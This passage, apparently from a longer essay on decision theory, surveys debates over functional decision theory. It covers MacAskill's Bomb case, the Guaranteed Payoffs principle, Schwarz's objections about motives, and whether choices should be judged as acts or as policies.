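In the discussion under Chappell's post, one participant tried to show that such a choice could matter to a real person. He asked a sceptic what he would do if an ordinary driver with Internet access rescued him and wanted $100. The sceptic could say he would pay, or he could say he would refuse, but a driver might later find this online and leave him in the desert. He could also promise to pay while secretly planning not to, which the participant thought a follower of CDT would have to do. The sceptic answered that he would want to pay someone who had saved his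 life. He agreed that the simplest way to appear honest is to be honest, but thought standard theory already accounted for such prudence.

Gratitude gives the sceptic a reason to pay, but only by changing what he wants. The agent Yudkowsky and Soares describe cares only about her life and her money, so she would need some other reason. Anyone who agrees that she should pay once she is safely in town has accepted that an earlier plan can justify a small, certain loss. William MacAskill's Bomb case makes the loss as large as possible.

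### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that she must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would choose. It put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if the simulation took Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note explaining that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so she can't gain anything by building a reputation.

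Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision procedure produced "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb.

The calculation is similar to Joe's. Suppose the simulation also read a note saying there was a bomb, and let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars.

| What she does on reading the note | What nearly always happens | What happens when the predictor errs | Average cost |
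|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Right | There is a bomb, and she pays $100 | There is no bomb or note, and she pays nothing | About $100 |
| Takes Left | There is no bomb or note, and she pays nothing | There is a bomb, and she burns to death | D × 10⁻²⁴ |

Before the prediction is made, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. If ten billion people faced the boxes once every second and all had the policy of taking Left, we would expect about one death every three million years. Left could still be the better policy with a far less accurate predictor. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10,000,000, an error rate below one in 100,000 is enough.

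These sums depend on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill's description leaves open, as a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out. If the simulation instead saw no bomb and no note, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when there is one. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost never plants a bomb. If it plants one by mistake, the agent sees the note, takes Right, pays $100 and lives. A follower of FDT who chose whole policies would adopt this one. She and a follower of CDT would therefore act differently in this case only if the simulation also faced an apparent bomb.

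The sums also depend on her having no doubts about the predictor. Suppose that, before reading the note, she thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody planted bombs in everyone's left box regardless of what they would do. If D is $10,000,000, a policy of taking Left would cost her an average of $10,000, and she should take Right even by FDT's standards. The same is true if she puts the chance at anything above 1 in 100,000. Hardly anyone would be more certain than that about a stranger's note, so in practice both sides should advise people to take Right.

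### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill's stipulations remove these doubts. He thinks the case then shows that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a person who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act will bring her should take the act with the highest payoff. The woman who has read the note knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation worse than even the least plausible recommendations of CDT or EDT. If someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of such facts, he replies that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

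The principle is very plausible for a choice between $5 and $10. But it also applies to the hitchhiker once she has reached town, and to someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box. If the hitchhiker cares only about money, the principle requires her to keep the $1,000, even though people who would keep it usually die in the desert.

The same conflict arises when only money is at stake. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin for someone. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $200, but only if it expects that she would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for the $100. People who would pay gain an average of $50 per toss, while those who would refuse gain nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, she is certain that paying will only lose her $100, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse. Someone who finds it reasonable to pay here can't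 reject taking Left in Bomb just because it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since paying violates it too.

MacAskill's supporters can accept this and recommend refusing. Their position is consistent, but they have to give up the idea that Guaranteed Payoffs is obvious enough to settle the dispute by itself.

### What FDT's defenders say about Bomb

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on 12 November 2021, accepts that FDT favours taking Left and defends the choice. People whose theory leads them to take Left almost never see the bomb, and they keep their lives and their $100. The post repeats an earlier commenter's comparison with people who die in a plane crash. We don't call them foolish for boarding, because we judge them by what they knew at the time.

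The comparison supports choosing the Left policy before the prediction. But the passengers didn't know their plane would crash, whereas the woman has read the note. She is more like someone who has boarded, learned for certain that the plane will crash, and can still get off for $100.

Demski's proposal to judge agents across a problem's whole construction doesn't depend on the comparison. Demski accepts that counting the cases without a bomb can look like changing the problem, since MacAskill describes a woman who already knows where the bomb is. He answers that the description includes a predictor who could have acted otherwise, so it is fair to count those possibilities. MacAskill can agree that these possibilities matter when evaluating her policy but deny that they give her a reason to burn to death.

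One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* thought the two sides were interpreting the problem differently. Most readers assume that the situation in the story is really happening, but defenders of updateless decision theory don't. If the woman would take Left, the scene with the bomb almost certainly never happens outside the predictor's simulation, although we can still ask what she would do in it. Another commenter found this incoherent because anything happening to her must be real. The first replied that she can't tell it is happening just from seeing it, because anyone predicting her response to a bomb has to work out how she responds to seeing one.

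This is easier to assess if we suppose that the simulation has experiences like hers, and that both versions of her care about the real woman's life and money. If she is sure to take Right, the simulation and the real woman both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either, and taking Left would give her a 50 percent chance of burning to death. If she is sure to take Left, every simulation sees a bomb but almost no real woman does, so when she sees one she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left harms nobody and saves the real woman $100. Each choice therefore looks best to someone who already expects to make it, and she can't tell which to expect just from the possibility that she is a simulation.

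*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, posted on 29 June 2026, rejects the idea that she might be the simulation. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then she knows she isn't the simulation. And if she were a self-interested simulation, she wouldn't care how much money the real woman had. The stipulation works only if her consciousness makes no difference to what she chooses, since otherwise the simulation would predict her choice poorly. But defenders of FDT don't need her to be uncertain about who she is, because their case for Left rests on the average outcome across the whole setup.

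The same post describes a case in which a predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and forecasts, with 99.9 percent accuracy, who would cut off a leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. It wakes only those people, so the average includes people who never wake up. According to the post, FDT requires those who wake to cut off a leg, which the author considers crazy because they are already awake.

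Suppose 1,000 sleepers would cut off a leg and 1,000 wouldn't. The predictor wakes 999 of the first group and one of the second. If waking is worth more than a leg, the first group does much better on average. But if we average only over people who wake, the person who keeps both legs does better. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* makes this comparison in a similar case about creating agents, where a CDT follower who is lucky enough to exist has an extra leg. FDT's defenders and critics disagree about whether to average over everyone who might have woken or only over the people who face the choice, with the critics favoring the latter.

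### Having the right motives instead

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but can make mistakes, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers usually leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

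Schwarz also thinks that whether FDT's followers do better depends on what we count. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. If we also count how often people face blackmailers, refusing may do better. He accepts that this would matter to an engineer designing an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime, but he thinks the engineer could get the same benefits without FDT by giving the agent different motives.

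Schwarz's examples are pride and concern for others. A proud man may prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer. If he follows CDT, he will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz makes a similar point about a woman in a prisoner's dilemma with her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A woman who cares only about her own sentence should confess under CDT. If she cares equally about both sentences, only their total matters. When the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse, so she doesn't need a new decision theory to justify it.

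This works well for the hitchhiker. If she values keeping her word at more than $1,000, CDT favours paying once she reaches town, and a driver who can see this will rescue her. Many people value their word that much. Joe's pride would have to be much stronger for CDT to favour ignoring Tom's threat, because he would have to prefer dying to shining a pair of shoes.

When Tom slips, a proud Joe dies just as a Joe who follows FDT does. A follower of CDT can still call the proud Joe's choice rational, because it gets him what he most wants. But if the objection to FDT was the loss itself, that objection also applies to pride.

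Pride can also do harm where nobody is making predictions. Suppose a mugger threatens everyone who passes, however they are likely to respond. Refusing doesn't make such threats any rarer, so a follower of FDT hands over her wallet. A man too proud to give in to any threat may be killed for refusing. An engineer could design a kind of pride that applies only when the threat depends on a prediction of the response. But she would then have to work out which threats those are, as FDT's defenders must too.

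Schwarz accepts that his well-designed agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. He may be right that we practically never meet a predictor with a million dollars to give away, but the driver in the hitchhiker case shows that much weaker predictors can matter.

Schwarz also has an example in which FDT does badly even by the engineer's standard. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So under FDT he should have children. An engineer designing only the son would have no reason to build him to follow FDT, because the son's design doesn't affect what the father did. FDT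 would be the better design only if the engineer were designing the whole family line and cared how many of its members came to exist.

### Judging the act or judging the policy

The two sides mostly agree about which policies do better on average. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, from an earlier round of the forum dispute, grants that people who one-box are better off on average, but says that decision theories are "not about what kind of agent you want to be". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* accepts that something like FDT may describe the best dispositions to have, but denies that this makes it an account of rational choice. By contrast, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* says that the whole point of FDT is to produce the most utility over a lifetime, even if it sometimes recommends strange acts.

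The table compares these views with Gauthier's weaker rule. It assumes that the people involved care only about their own lives, health and money, and that whoever responds to them does so by modelling how they decide.

| Case | Judging the act at the time (CDT) | Gauthier's weaker rule | Judging the policy beforehand (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom threatens Joe by mistake | Give in | Give in | Ignore him |
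| Toxin, once the money has arrived | Don't drink | Drink | Drink |
| Hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
| Bomb, after reading the note | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left |

Gauthier's weaker rule will probably match many people's intuitions about all four cases, but it doesn't maximise anything at any single time. Its followers do worse than FDT's when judged beforehand, because they can't deter Tom, and worse than CDT's when judged at the moment of choice, because they drink the toxin and pay the driver.

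The formal case for judging policies rather than individual acts is that doing so can't make the average result worse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an agent who chooses a policy can always choose to act as she would if she decided after each observation. An agent who decides only after each observation can't always follow the best policy. For example, she pays a blackmailer, although she would have committed herself beforehand to refusing. The agent who chooses a policy therefore does at least as well on the average calculated before any observation. Someone who judges each act at the time can accept all this and still deny that the earlier average determines what is rational now.

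We can decide when to judge a choice without first deciding between causal and evidential reasoning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies theories by whether they use evidential, causal or functional reasoning, and by whether they are "updateless" (choosing a whole decision rule without conditioning on the observation) or "updateful" (choosing an act in light of it). This gives six theories, including an updateless version of CDT that one-boxes. So a person can keep the causal theorist's view that only effects matter and still assess policies from before the prediction.

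MacAskill proposes keeping both evaluations. His "global" version of CDT assesses anything we can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters, by whether it maximises expected utility. It may then be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is right in each one. He sees no contradiction, because one judgement is about a character and the other is about an act. He thinks blackmail and the hitchhiker can be treated similarly. But the hitchhiker can't act on both judgements. If she becomes someone who pays, she will do what his theory counts as wrong when she reaches town, but if she is someone who won't pay, she probably won't get there.

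*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on 8 July 2026, tries to end the dispute by treating FDT's distinctive advice as something like cooperation with one's past self rather than as decision theory. The post holds that this gives the same recommendations in practice. FDT's critics could then keep the word "rational" for the act that is best at the time. The hitchhiker at the cash machine would still have to decide whether her earlier plan gives her a reason to pay.
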